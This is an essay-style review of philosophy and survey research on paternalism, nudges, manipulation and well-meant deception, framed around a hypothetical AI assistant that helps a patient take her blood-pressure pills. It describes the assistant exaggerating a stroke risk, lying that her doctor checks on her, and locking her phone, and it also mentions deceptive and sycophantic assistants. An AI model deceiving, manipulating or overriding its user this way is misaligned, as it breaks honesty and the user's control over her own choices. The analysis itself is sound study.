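# Public acceptance of benevolent paternalism and manipulation by AI systems

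## What counts as paternalism, manipulation and well-meant deception

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices or beliefs without their consent and for their own good. Standard examples are a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor who keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient. An AI assistant that handles someone's calendar, messages and purchases can now do similar things, by reminding, steering, misleading or blocking that person many times a day. Surveys and experiments can show whether the public accepts this, but the results depend heavily on which of these practices people have in mind.

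Take Ruth, who has high blood pressure and a prescription for one pill every morning. She often misses it. An AI assistant on her phone could help in five ways:

- (a) It reminds her at eight o'clock each morning.
- (b) It reorders the pills every month unless she cancels.
- (c) It exaggerates a risk. A red screen warns that missing pills "can lead to a stroke", which is true of long neglect but gives Ruth a wildly inflated idea of what one missed pill does.
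- (d) It lies. A message states that her doctor checks every morning whether she has taken the pill, and the doctor does no such thing.
- (e) It locks her phone until a sensor in the pill box registers that she has taken the pill.

### Paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines an act as paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, lacks that person's consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values.

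The phone lock meets all three conditions if Ruth's family switches it on for her sake and without asking her. If Ruth switched it on herself because she knows her own habits, she has consented and the lock is a form of self-binding, at least until she changes her mind and cannot turn it off. Dworkin treats "without consent" as broader than "against her will", since someone who does not know what is happening neither consents nor refuses. This matters for software because much of its influence goes unnoticed. The condition about motive is hard to apply to commercial products, since a company that earns a commission on every refill has more than one reason to keep Ruth on her pills. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong.

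Paternalists differ over how far interference may go. In an example of John Stuart Mill's, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can make him understand the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft position as the view that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. A soft paternalist can therefore approve of quite forceful help if Ruth misses her pill because she forgets, but has to leave her alone if she has thought it over and stopped because the pills make her dizzy.

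Paternalists also disagree about whether to override people's ends or only their means. "Weak" paternalists would correct only the means, as when Ruth wants to avoid a stroke but underestimates how much missed doses raise her risk. "Strong" paternalists would also overrule her ends, for instance if she cares more about a clear head than a longer life. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, raises the same issue by asking when an AI system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term flourishing. It also asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing.

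### Nudges, persuasion and force

The reminder and the automatic reorder are nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for any feature of how a choice is set up that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or much altering economic incentives. Their examples include a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and a pension scheme that enrols employees automatically. The pension scheme and Ruth's monthly reorder both rely on a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.

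Researchers often sort nudges by the kind of thinking involved. System 1 nudges work through quick, automatic responses. The reorder is a System 1 nudge because it depends on people's tendency to leave things as they are. System 2 nudges, such as nutrition labels, work by informing deliberation. The reminder is also a System 2 nudge, because it brings a fact to Ruth's attention and leaves the decision to her.

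Thaler and Sunstein named their programme libertarian paternalism, but Dworkin doubts that "paternalism" is the right word and thinks "benevolence" would do as well. On his analysis, a warning on a cigarette packet is not paternalistic, because it interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy. The same is true of Ruth's reminder. The reorder is closer to paternalism, and much depends on what she knows about it. She may see only that the pills keep arriving, or she may also know that someone arranged this to keep her on the medicine, or even that it works because people seldom bother to cancel. Dworkin distinguishes these levels of transparency, and he finds subliminal messages, which lack even the lowest level, morally dubious even if they have little effect.

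Rational persuasion and coercion are older forms of influence than the nudge, which falls between them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. The assistant would be persuading Ruth if it showed her the actual stroke figures with and without the drug. Coercion means constraining a person's options until only one of them makes sense. The phone lock comes close, though Ruth can still skip the pill if she accepts a day without her phone. The lock is also an override, which means that a system blocks, reverses or replaces a person's choice. The paper observes that persuasion is almost always acceptable and coercion almost never is, but that both are forthright. The lock is forthright because Ruth knows exactly what it is for.

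### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, whether or not it uses falsehood. The exaggerated stroke warning counts as manipulation, but explaining why is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides, and the person is not aware of this and could not easily become aware. The stroke warning qualifies if Ruth does not realise that the wording is meant to frighten her. The automatic reorder might qualify too, since they call the cafeteria nudge "plausibly manipulative", though they do not consider nutrition labels manipulative.

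This account has difficulty with obvious influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples that people commonly count as manipulation even though the target notices them. If Ruth's reminder came back every two minutes with a sadder face each time, she would notice. Susser and colleagues answer that such open tactics are usually failed attempts at concealment, because an influence that someone has noticed becomes one more thing to consider. This answer seems strained for nagging, which works by being noticeable. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that manipulation is sometimes overt and looks for a different account.

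Another long-standing idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis as popularly imagined. It would exclude the stroke warning, because Ruth does reason: she thinks she is in danger and sensibly takes the pill. If the idea is broadened to include any non-rational influence, it covers far too much, including graphic anti-smoking campaigns and dressing up for a job interview. Several philosophers therefore now hold that manipulation damages a person's reasoning but doesn't have to bypass it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating the target's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. The stroke warning easily fits this definition.

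Klenk looks at the influencer instead. On his "indifference view", influence is manipulative when the influencer did not choose it in order to reveal reasons to the target. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he dropped his earlier term for this, "carelessness", because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them are scheming. The view suits software that learns from results. An assistant might try one message after another and keep whichever most often gets Ruth to take her pill. It could settle on the stroke warning without anyone at the company having planned it. It could also settle on an honest reminder, and Klenk's view might count that as manipulative too, because the assistant did not choose it for its honesty.

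Such a system also makes it harder to maintain that manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes several responses. One can drop the requirement, deny that algorithms manipulate, say that they manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care.

On all of these accounts, well-meant manipulation is still manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. They argue that manipulation always does process harm because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. Whether it also does outcome harm depends on whether it works and whether the change is bad for the person. The stroke warning could therefore wrong Ruth even if it made her healthier. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that AI persuasion toward healthier behaviour may use manipulative means.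 Susser and colleagues add that a large enough benefit might justify the harm. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since so much of it helps ordinary social life run smoothly.

Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. That is reasonable in a safety test, but a survey that asks whether people approve of manipulation in a good cause needs a definition that doesn't assume manipulation is harmful or wrong.

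### Deception and lies

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief, which doesn't require a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the examples of wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, remaining silent, and the "palter", a true statement that the speaker uses to imply something false. A robot can deceive people about itself, for instance by displaying an emotion it does not have. The stroke warning is a palter, so it is both deception and manipulation. It would have been a lie if the figure had been invented. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, imagines a doctor who wants a patient to exercise and sleep more and tells her that she will almost certainly go blind otherwise, despite knowing that the risk is minuscule.

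A lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to believe. The message about the doctor's daily check is an example. If Ruth doesn't believe the message, it is still a lie, but it hasn't deceived her.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts a definition by Ward and colleagues that relies on behaviour, so it can be applied without deciding whether software has beliefs. Under this definition, an algorithm is deceptive if its operation causes someone to accept a false claim while the algorithm does not operate as though the claim were true. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that a doctor checks daily, and she believes it. The assistant is deceptive if it plans its own messages on the basis that no doctor is watching.

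A prosocial lie is one meant to benefit someone other than the liar. Stokke calls such lies altruistic and cites the old case of lying to a murderer about where the intended victim is. That lie protects a third person, whereas a paternalistic lie is meant to benefit the person who hears it. In the narrower sense that matters for experiments, the liar must also be guessing what is best for that person. In the lie about Ruth's doctor, the liar guesses that she would rather be healthy than correctly informed.

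It is less obvious why such a lie counts as interference. The phone lock takes an option away, but after the lie Ruth can still skip her pill, with the same consequences as before. She now expects an awkward conversation with her doctor if she does. Dworkin points out that many lies make an option more difficult to take without making its consequences worse, and that the person facing the difficulty is unaware of it. If autonomy includes making up one's own mind on undistorted information, the lie interferes with autonomy even though every option stays open.

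Some paternalistic lies don't steer any particular decision. Police might tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a crash, knowing that he did not, to spare her pain. Stokke suggests that this lie still reduces her control over her own life by distorting her perception of it. He also describes a lie that removes an option without deceiving anyone. An employee asks for a cigarette break, and his boss, who thinks he should smoke less, says there is no time, although both know there is plenty.

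Ruth can agree to a lock in advance and it will still keep her out, but if she agrees to a particular lie with full knowledge of it, she won't believe it. She could perhaps give general consent by telling the assistant to mislead her whenever that would help, but then it is doubtful whether the lies would be paternalistic.

### Who is influenced, who gains and who pays

If Ruth installed the assistant herself, she is its target (the person influenced), its beneficiary (the person who gains) and its buyer (the person who chooses or pays for it). These roles can easily belong to different people. Her daughter may buy the assistant for her, or her insurer may supply it free and gain from lower hospital bills. If the assistant tells her doctor, at Ruth's request, that she has never missed a dose, the doctor is the target. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who use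 their own AI agents to manipulate others, agents that steer their own users, and attackers who hijack an agent. It also includes advertisers, platform operators and developers who shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives.

A deceptive AI assistant misleads its user or other people as part of what someone wants it to do. Ruth's daughter might choose one because it will tell Ruth that the doctor is checking. Sycophancy, a different failing, is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic assistant would assure Ruth that a few missed pills are nothing to worry about.

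Many survey respondents have none of these roles. They are outside observers who read about someone like Ruth and judge the case. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly vary the details of such short stories, for example whether the assistant lies or locks the phone, to see which details change people's judgments.

Public acceptance can be measured in several ways. Acceptability is how far respondents approve of a practice when asked about it. Trust is their readiness to rely on the system, and willingness to buy is what they say they would pay for or install. Answers to questions about any of these record stated preferences or attitudes, while what people actually install, pay for and keep using shows their revealed preferences. Akbulut and colleagues made a related distinction in their experiments, recording changes of belief, commitments in principle and commitments of money as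 separate outcomes.

These measures can diverge because an observer can condemn the lie to Ruth without giving anything up, whereas her daughter has to weigh it against the fear of a stroke. If Ruth never discovers the lie, she may go on using the assistant contentedly for years, so her choice shows that she likes the product but does not show what she thinks of the deception.

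## Surveys on nudges: what people approve of

Most of the evidence on public acceptance of well-meant steering comes from surveys of outside observers, who are given a one- or two-sentence description of a policy and asked whether they approve. Nearly all the policies are nudges, usually by governments, and hardly any involve a falsehood. The surveys therefore provide a good deal of evidence about attitudes to reminders, warnings and defaults, but only a little about attitudes to lies.

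The best-known result of surveys on nudges is that majorities approve of most of them. That seems right for the nudges researchers have asked about, but approval varies widely with the nudge's purpose, and the questions leave out much that would matter to someone living with the nudge.

### An American survey of 34 nudges

In *Do People Like Nudges?*, Sunstein (2016) asked a nationally representative sample of 563 Americans (margin of error about four percentage points) whether they approved of 34 hypothetical nudges. Majorities approved of 22 and rejected 12.

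| Nudge | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie labels at chain restaurants | 87% | 92% | 77% |
| Government encourages automatic enrolment in savings plans | 80% | 88% | 73% |
| Graphic warnings on cigarette packets | 74% | 77% | 68% |
| Government requires large employers to enrol staff automatically | 71% | 78% | 62% |
| Drivers must state whether they want to be organ donors | 70% | 75% | 62% |
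| Wife takes husband's surname by default | 58% | 61% | 57% |
| Emotive campaign against obesity | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Subliminal cinema advertisements against smoking and overeating | 41% | 47% | 42% |
| Carbon charge added to air tickets by default | 36% | 43% | 25% |
| 50-dollar Red Cross donation on tax returns by default | 27% | 30% | 20% |
| Voters registered as Democrats by default | 26% | 32% | 16% |
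| Husband takes wife's surname by default | 24% | 28% | 18% |

The savings plan and the Red Cross donation are both defaults that move people's money, but 80% approved of the first and only 27% of the second. The choice of charity hardly mattered, since 26% approved of a default donation to an animal welfare society. Sunstein's explanation is that people don't want anyone to use their inertia or inattention to impose a loss on them. Employees keep the money that goes into a savings plan, but a donation gives it away, and people want to be asked first.

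Organ donation fits this explanation. Most Americans in Sunstein's survey approved of requiring drivers to state whether they want to be donors. William Hagman and colleagues surveyed 952 people in Sweden and the United States. Among Americans, 43% accepted presumed consent to donation and 46% accepted a default carbon charge on flights, compared with over 60% of Swedes for each. By the same reasoning, people would probably approve of automatically reordering Ruth's pills if she wants them and keeps forgetting to order them, but they might not if she ends up paying for pills she had meant to give up.

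Sunstein finds that people reject nudges for two main reasons. First, they reject nudges whose aims they consider illegitimate, such as favouring one party or religion. More than two-thirds of Democrats, for example, rejected the default that would have helped their own party. Second, they reject nudges that go against the interests or values of most of the people affected. He attributes the gap in approval between the two surname defaults to this second reason, because one matches what most couples do and the other reverses it. Men and women gave the same answers on both.

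He had hoped to show that people also reject nudges because they are manipulative, but could not. He wrote the obesity campaign to provoke disapproval. It showed obese children struggling to exercise and an adult who likened obesity to "a terrible curse", but 57% of respondents approved of it. Two-fifths approved of even subliminal advertising, which by almost any account bypasses reasoning, when it was meant to discourage smoking and overeating.

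Sunstein cites one clear counterexample, from a survey by Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers. Their respondents supported most of 23 nudges but rejected as manipulative the use of progressively narrowing road markings to give drivers the illusion of speeding up. This is one of the few items in the literature that works by making people perceive something false for their own safety. A single item is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the general approval of nudges extends to deception.

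Respondents were also much less likely to approve of policies without an opt-out. In a smaller survey of 309 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Sunstein compared nudges with mandates that had the same aim. Approval of automatic saving at 3% of pay was 69% when people could opt out and 19% when they could not. Without an opt-out, approval also fell from 77% to 43% for safe-sex education and from 56% to 24% for teaching about intelligent design. The sample was not representative, but that is unlikely to account for the 50-point drop for automatic saving.

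### Fifteen nudges in many countries

Sunstein and Lucia Reisch, who studies consumer behaviour at Copenhagen Business School, then asked representative online samples in Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary and Italy about a shorter list of 15 nudges. The list covered health, safety and the environment, and included calorie labels, default green energy and a weekly meat-free day in public cafeterias. The results resembled the American ones, and majorities again opposed subliminal advertising and default donations.

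Later rounds brought the total to 20,501 respondents in 16 countries. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2019), in *Trusting Nudges?*, sort the countries into three groups. Strong majorities in Germany, the United States and most other Western democracies approve of nudges that suit most citizens' interests and have legitimate aims. In South Korea and China, overwhelming majorities approve of nearly every nudge on the list. Majorities in Denmark, Hungary and Japan usually approve too, but they are noticeably smaller. The Chinese figures, between 80% and 90%, need caution because government monitoring of internet use may have affected the answers, as the researchers acknowledge.

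Their own survey, from 2017 and 2018, covered Flanders, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States, with between 966 and 1,535 people in each. Respondents approved or disapproved of each of the 15 policies, which were presented as hypothetical. They also rated their trust in ten institutions, including the police, the courts, parliament, universities and the United Nations, from 1 to 7, and the ratings were added to give a score between 10 and 70.

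Respondents with higher trust scores were more likely to approve of nudges. For the policy of encouraging electricity companies to enrol customers in green energy by default, the estimated chance of approval was 55% for a respondent with the lowest possible trust score and almost 95% for one with the highest. Across all 15 nudges, each extra point of trust was associated with about a third of a percentage point more approval, other things being equal. The difference between the lowest and highest possible scores is therefore about 20 percentage points, or three more nudges approved out of 15. Trust in other people made no difference.

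This correlation could arise without trust causing approval, since people who like active government may both trust its institutions and approve of its policies. In *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity*, Petrescu, Hollands and colleagues (2016) found that trust in government did not significantly predict approval of any of the five policies they tested. They measured trust differently, and they also took account of how effective people thought each policy would be. Both results could hold if trust matters because people who trust a government expect its policies to work, but neither study tested this.

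Responses also reflected self-interest. In the five-country survey, smokers tended to disapprove of anti-smoking campaigns, and frequent meat-eaters tended to disapprove of the meat-free day. Sunstein and colleagues remark that one might have expected the opposite, since people with a harmful habit could welcome help in breaking it. A systematic review of health policies by Stephanie Diepeveen and colleagues likewise found that support was highest among people who did not engage in the targeted behaviour. Some of the approval in these surveys is therefore for policies meant to change other people's behaviour.

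According to the abstract of the five-country study, strong majorities supported all the nudges in all five countries. The discussion limits this to most nudges in most countries, which is the safer reading given how earlier respondents in several of these countries reacted to default donations.

### Money in Australia and COVID-19 in four Arab countries

Newer surveys have moved beyond general government policy to areas such as personal finance. Van den Akker and Sunstein (2025) recruited 2,100 Australians for *Do people like financial nudges?* and analysed the answers of 1,891. They described 18 interventions, such as a default credit-card repayment, a comparison with other people's spending and a savings goal with progress reports. Each intervention had two versions, one of which explained how it influenced behaviour, making 36 scenarios. Each participant read eight scenarios and rated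 their agreement with six statements about each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The interventions received average ratings of about 3.5 for approval, for clear benefits and for being ethical. The average rating for being manipulative was 2.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint of 3. The researchers conclude that people did not, on average, experience the interventions as manipulative. That seems too generous, because an average at the midpoint means that people neither agreed nor disagreed overall, and the ratings were spread widely enough that a fair number of respondents must have seen manipulation. A more accurate conclusion would be that moderate approval can coexist with a good deal of suspicion.

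Only one of the 36 scenarios had an average approval below the midpoint. In it, a bank helps people avoid overspending by letting them hide their balance or by showing only a range, such as "between $330 and $380". It scored 2.90 for approval and 3.27 for being manipulative. The bank tells customers nothing false, but they have less accurate information about their own money. A payday transfer into savings, also automatic, was among the most popular scenarios, with an approval score of 3.75. Respondents seem to have minded the withheld information more than the automation, though the survey did not isolate that difference.

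The added explanations made no measurable difference to any of the six ratings. This is weak evidence about the effect of openness, because the versions without them already revealed much of how the nudges work. For instance, the basic credit-card scenario mentions research showing that people tend to pick the option a company has preselected.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and employs van den Akker. The study asked about interventions that the bank had used or was considering, so it leaves out those that a less scrupulous bank might try.

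Makki, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of COVID-19-related nudges in the Arab world*, surveyed 698 students and staff at universities in Egypt, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between November 2020 and January 2022. Approval of eight measures ranged from 49.9% to 95.4%:

- distance markers on supermarket floors, 95.4%
- fruit and vegetables shown first in grocery apps, 88.8%
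- publishing how infections had happened, without names, 86.5%
- letters in which elderly people beg relatives to follow the rules, 84.1%
- parks marked out in squares for at most ten people, 82.0%
- an app that tracks users by GPS, including people in quarantine, 72.8%
- billboards that give away television plots, to keep people off the roads, 52.0%
- publishing the number and nationalities of people who broke the curfew, 49.9%

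The respondents do not represent the general public in the four countries. Their median age was 22, more than half came from one university in Beirut, and fewer than 4% of eligible people at each university took part. The differences between the measures are more informative than the approval levels. People who worried more about the virus were more willing to accept strong measures. Of those with high concern, 78.6% approved of GPS tracking, compared with 66.5% of the others.

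### What raises and lowers approval

Approval of a nudge depends more on its purpose, and on the motives people attribute to whoever is behind it, than on the technique. In Sunstein's survey, approval of defaults ranged from 80% down to 21% for a census that presumes people are Christian. He also asked people on Mechanical Turk about a law that would make women see a sonogram and hear the fetus's heartbeat before an abortion, and about 28% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans approved. David Tannenbaum and colleagues found that support for the same intervention depended on whether the researchers attributed it to the George W. Bush or the Obama administration. As Sunstein argues, people may well have no opinion of nudging as such.

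Researchers disagree about whether people prefer nudges that benefit the person nudged. Jung and Mellers, in *American attitudes toward nudges*, cite the survey by Hagman and colleagues as showing that people prefer such nudges to ones that benefit society. Sunstein reads the same survey as showing slightly more support for nudges that protect third parties. The percentages he quotes could support either reading. Among nudges that benefit others, a message that paying tax is the right thing to do had over 80% support in both countries, while presumed organ donation did badly in America. How much the person has to give up may matter more than who benefits.

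Technique has a smaller effect on approval. People usually prefer information to defaults, or System 2 nudges to System 1 nudges, although they often approve of both. In the Australian survey the difference was about 0.15 points on the five-point scale, and van den Akker and Sunstein caution that the two groups contained quite different interventions.

An obvious explanation is that people object to influence they do not notice, but the evidence for this from Gidon Felsen and colleagues is ambiguous. They asked 2,775 people in the United States and Canada how a company's programme for, say, healthier eating would affect their willingness to take a job there. People preferred programmes that worked through conscious deliberation, generally by half a point to one point on a nine-point scale. But the "conscious" eating programme provided nutrition labels, while the "subconscious" one moved the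 crisps and chocolate, so participants may simply have liked labels better.

Petrescu and colleagues separated the two explanations. They asked 1,093 people in England and 1,082 in the United States about five ways for a government to reduce the consumption of sugary drinks. They described the same policies to everyone but randomly divided participants into three groups. They told one group that the policies work through conscious processes, told another that people would not be aware of how the policies affected them, and told the third nothing about the mechanism. The percentages below are weighted to match each country's population.

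| Policy | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Public education | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Less prominent shelf position | 67.6% | 64.4% |
| Smaller portions | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| Different container shape | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| Tax | 45.4% | 40.7% |

Calling a policy non-conscious did not lower approval. For all three nudges in both countries, estimated approval was very slightly higher than in the group that learned nothing, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is a better test than Felsen's because the policy stayed the same, and it suggests that the hidden mechanism is not what most people object to. Petrescu and colleagues add that Felsen's wording, "subconsciously-driven bias", may have sounded unpleasant. Still, their respondents were observers who had just read about the mechanism. Someone who discovers after a year that a shop has been steering her might react differently, which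 is a question for the experiments on disclosure and consent.

The table also shows the third regularity, that approval falls as policies become more intrusive. Education gets the most approval and tax the least, with the nudges in between. Sunstein's mandates fit this pattern, but the Arab survey fits it only loosely. Makki and colleagues ranked their measures on a ladder of intrusiveness devised by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body. GPS tracking ranked as the most intrusive, yet it was far more popular than the television spoilers or the published nationalities. Makki and colleagues suggest that collectivist values and trust in authorities may explain this, but they measured neither. A simpler possibility is that respondents disliked punishment and the singling out of foreigners more than surveillance. The ladder measures how far a policy restricts choice, and people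 evidently object to other things too.

### Popular nudges and effective nudges

Perceived effectiveness was by far the best predictor of approval in the study of sugary drinks. Respondents who rated a policy one standard deviation more effective had roughly five to nine times the odds of accepting it. Part of this may be rationalisation, as Petrescu and colleagues note that people may judge a policy ineffective because they dislike it, and that this could explain why they underrate taxes.

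Other studies suggest that beliefs about effectiveness do influence approval. When Rachel Pechey and colleagues varied the expected effect of alcohol policies, people's acceptance of those policies changed. In a national American survey that Sunstein reports in *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)*, majorities preferred System 2 nudges, such as information, to System 1 nudges, such as defaults, in important contexts. But large numbers changed their minds when asked to assume that the System 1 nudge was significantly more effective.

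People often misjudge which nudges work. Romain Cadario and Pierre Chandon studied nudges for healthy eating and found that the more effective a nudge was, the less people accepted it. Approval rose only with how effective people believed the nudge to be. Van den Akker and Sunstein conclude that the public needs better information about which interventions work.

That might help, but it assumes that people dislike effective nudges only because they underrate them. Some may dislike them because they are hard to resist, and better information would not remove that objection. If the finding holds beyond food, software that keeps whatever changes behaviour most would tend to end up with the techniques its users like least. A company that chose techniques by opinion poll would tend to get popular ones that have little effect.

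### How much the majorities show

The number of nudges that most people support in a survey depends on which ones the researcher includes. *Which Nudges Do People Like?* (Sunstein, 2019) describes the 22 popular items as much more realistic examples of what democracies have adopted or seriously considered than the 12 unpopular ones. But policies that have got that far have already passed a test of public opinion, so their popularity is not very surprising. People would presumably have been much less approving of a list of techniques that companies use to sell subscriptions.

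The wording of the items also raises approval. The Arab items open with a purpose, such as limiting the spread of the coronavirus, and many of the Australian ones open with a problem, such as "Many people do not save enough". The items seldom mention drawbacks, people who lose out or the chance that the nudge will fail. In Sunstein's survey, 53% approved of printing the incumbent's name first on every ballot, although being listed first can win votes. Sunstein thinks that many of them did not realize this and would change their minds if told. He also points out how much framing can change ethical judgments. For example, most people deny that a government should value young lives above old ones, yet most would rather save 70 small children than 75 people over 80.

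A yes-or-no question about one policy also doesn't show what people would choose if they had alternatives. Shai Davidai and Eldar Shafir found that people favoured educational nudges over non-educational ones when they judged the two side by side, but liked both about equally when they judged each separately. Neither method is obviously right, because a citizen comparing policies sees them together, while a phone user usually encounters one default at a time.

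Some of the approval may not mean much. In Sunstein's survey, 16% of Republicans approved of registering voters as Democrats by default, and 23% of all respondents approved of a campaign to convince people that criticising the president is unpatriotic. Some of them surely meant it, but others were probably agreeing with whatever they were asked about, which would also add a few points to approval of the popular items.

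Approving of a hypothetical policy also has no consequences for survey respondents. When Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, proposed limiting the size of sugary drinks, a poll found that 60% of New Yorkers opposed the plan. Industry-funded groups had run advertisements attacking it as a threat to freedom. In the later survey by Petrescu and colleagues, about half of Americans accepted smaller portions. The two polls asked different questions of different populations, so the gap proves little. But unlike a hypothetical policy in a survey, a real proposal attracts opponents with money and arguments.

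Sunstein and his co-authors concede that survey answers may not reveal people's true beliefs or how they would react to real policies. They also acknowledge that they gave respondents no information about effectiveness and did not compare nudges with taxes or bans. Sunstein defends the surveys on more modest grounds. He argues that elected officials will respond to public opinion whatever philosophers think of it, and that the judgments of people who might be nudged are some evidence, though not conclusive, about whether nudges are ethical. He adds that when officials are unsure whether a policy is desirable, a commitment to self-government gives them a reason to consider what citizens want.

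The data also support the defenders on some points. Respondents rejected some nudges, and their rejections follow an intelligible pattern that recurs in several countries. When Sunstein and colleagues repeated the 15 questions in Denmark, Germany and South Korea, approval had barely changed, even though South Korea had gone through a political upheaval in the meantime. Random or thoughtless answers would not produce differences of 50 points between two defaults. Some caution is warranted because Sunstein helped invent the idea of nudging and co-wrote much of this research, including the Australian and Arab studies. But Hagman and colleagues, Jung and Mellers, and Petrescu and colleagues worked separately from him and also found majority support for most of the nudges they tested.

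This defence is good enough for a government that wants to know whether calorie labels will cause an outcry, but less useful to a company that wants to know whether people would accept steering from a product they use themselves. The Australian survey asked the same people whether they approved of the interventions and whether they would use them. Approval averaged 3.50 and willingness to use them 3.26, falling to 3.20 when the offer came from their own bank. Participants with better financial knowledge considered the interventions less manipulative than others did, but were less willing to use them. They may have felt that they did not need help themselves and approved of the interventions for other people.

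## Experiments on disclosure, consent and who is being influenced

Surveys measure how much people approve of a nudge but seldom show why. Researchers can investigate the reasons with experiments that keep the nudge the same and vary its target, its sponsor, or whether people know about it and have agreed to it.

### "People" and "you"

Australians approved of financial nudges slightly more than they wanted to use them. Two American experiments suggest that one reason is that people support a policy less when it is described as influencing them rather than people in general. In the first, researchers asked 85 people on Mechanical Turk to rate four government policies, such as raising the price of petrol. Some participants read that when "people" have to pay more they will drive less, while others read the same sentence with "you". Support was about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale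 among those who read "you". The second experiment, with 296 people and 16 policies, found a gap of about 0.4 points.

Participants who read "you" thought the policy was less likely to work, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference in support. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people expect others to be more easily influenced than they are themselves. Participants who read "you" did not expect more unintended consequences.

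Only three of the 16 policies were nudges, and most of the others were taxes, fines or tax breaks. The word "you" may also have drawn attention to personal costs, which the researchers did not measure. Still, participants in the second experiment who read neither wording reported thinking mainly about the effect on people in general, so a standard survey question about nudges probably measures what respondents approve of for others, even if it never mentions other people.

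### Whose nudge it is

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, described five nudges in neutral terms to 462 American adults and added a randomly chosen example to each. One nudge was to tell people how others behave in the same situation. Some participants read that this could get more high earners to claim tax breaks, and others that it could get more poor families to claim food assistance. The researchers asked everyone to put the example aside and judge the technique in general.

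Participants' ratings still depended on the politics of the example. Very liberal participants rated a technique about 0.62 standard deviations higher when it came with a liberal example, and very conservative ones rated it 0.26 higher with a conservative example. In a second experiment, 355 people read about automatic enrolment in pension plans under a law that both the Bush and Obama administrations had enforced. The researchers mentioned only one president to each participant, which produced gaps of 0.51 and 0.60 standard deviations at the two ends of the political scale. The gaps were no smaller among experienced officials. They were estimated at 0.7 standard deviations or more among 107 senior state and local leaders and among 48 mayors, although the result for the mayors was not statistically significant.

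When the researchers left out the example and the sponsor, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges alike. Participants with more libertarian views liked all the nudges less, so some people objected on principle. But when the researchers gave an example, ratings depended much more on what participants thought of its aim.

The ratings included how manipulative and coercive each technique seemed. A respondent who calls a practice manipulative may partly mean that she dislikes its purpose, so it is hard to tell from surveys whether people object to manipulation itself.

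People who share a policy's aim may also still not accept the policy. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018), 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States imagined working for a firm that offered an attractive savings account. One group could choose to join a scheme that paid 8% of their salary into the account every month until they cancelled. The others read that the government required employers to enrol everyone in the same scheme, but that they could opt out.

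| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join if free to choose | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Would stay in if the government required enrolment | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Of those who would join, share who dislike the government's version | 59% | 26% | 42% |

The ranges in the middle row come from two versions of the questionnaire that asked the questions in different orders. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that some students were showing reactance, or resisting pressure to restore a sense of freedom. Inertia usually makes defaults effective, but it could not affect the answers here because every student had to respond and no money was at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attitudes than about how many employees would leave a real scheme.

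Arad and Rubinstein also measured how much effectiveness people would give up to avoid a method they disliked. Students compared two ways for the government to encourage healthy eating in workplace cafeterias: green labels on healthy food, and background music that unconsciously puts people off unhealthy food. Between 55% and 67% preferred the labels even when the music would work better. Hardly anyone disagreed with the aim. Opponents of the music worried mostly about manipulation and about what the government might try next. About half of those who did not oppose the music were also concerned about manipulation.

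Opposition to the music was lower when an employer played it than when the government did. It fell from 45% to 18% in Israel and from 31% to 14% in the United States, with a smaller and less certain drop in Germany. The Israeli and German students still thought that what people eat was even less the employer's business than the government's.

### Influences that people consider undue

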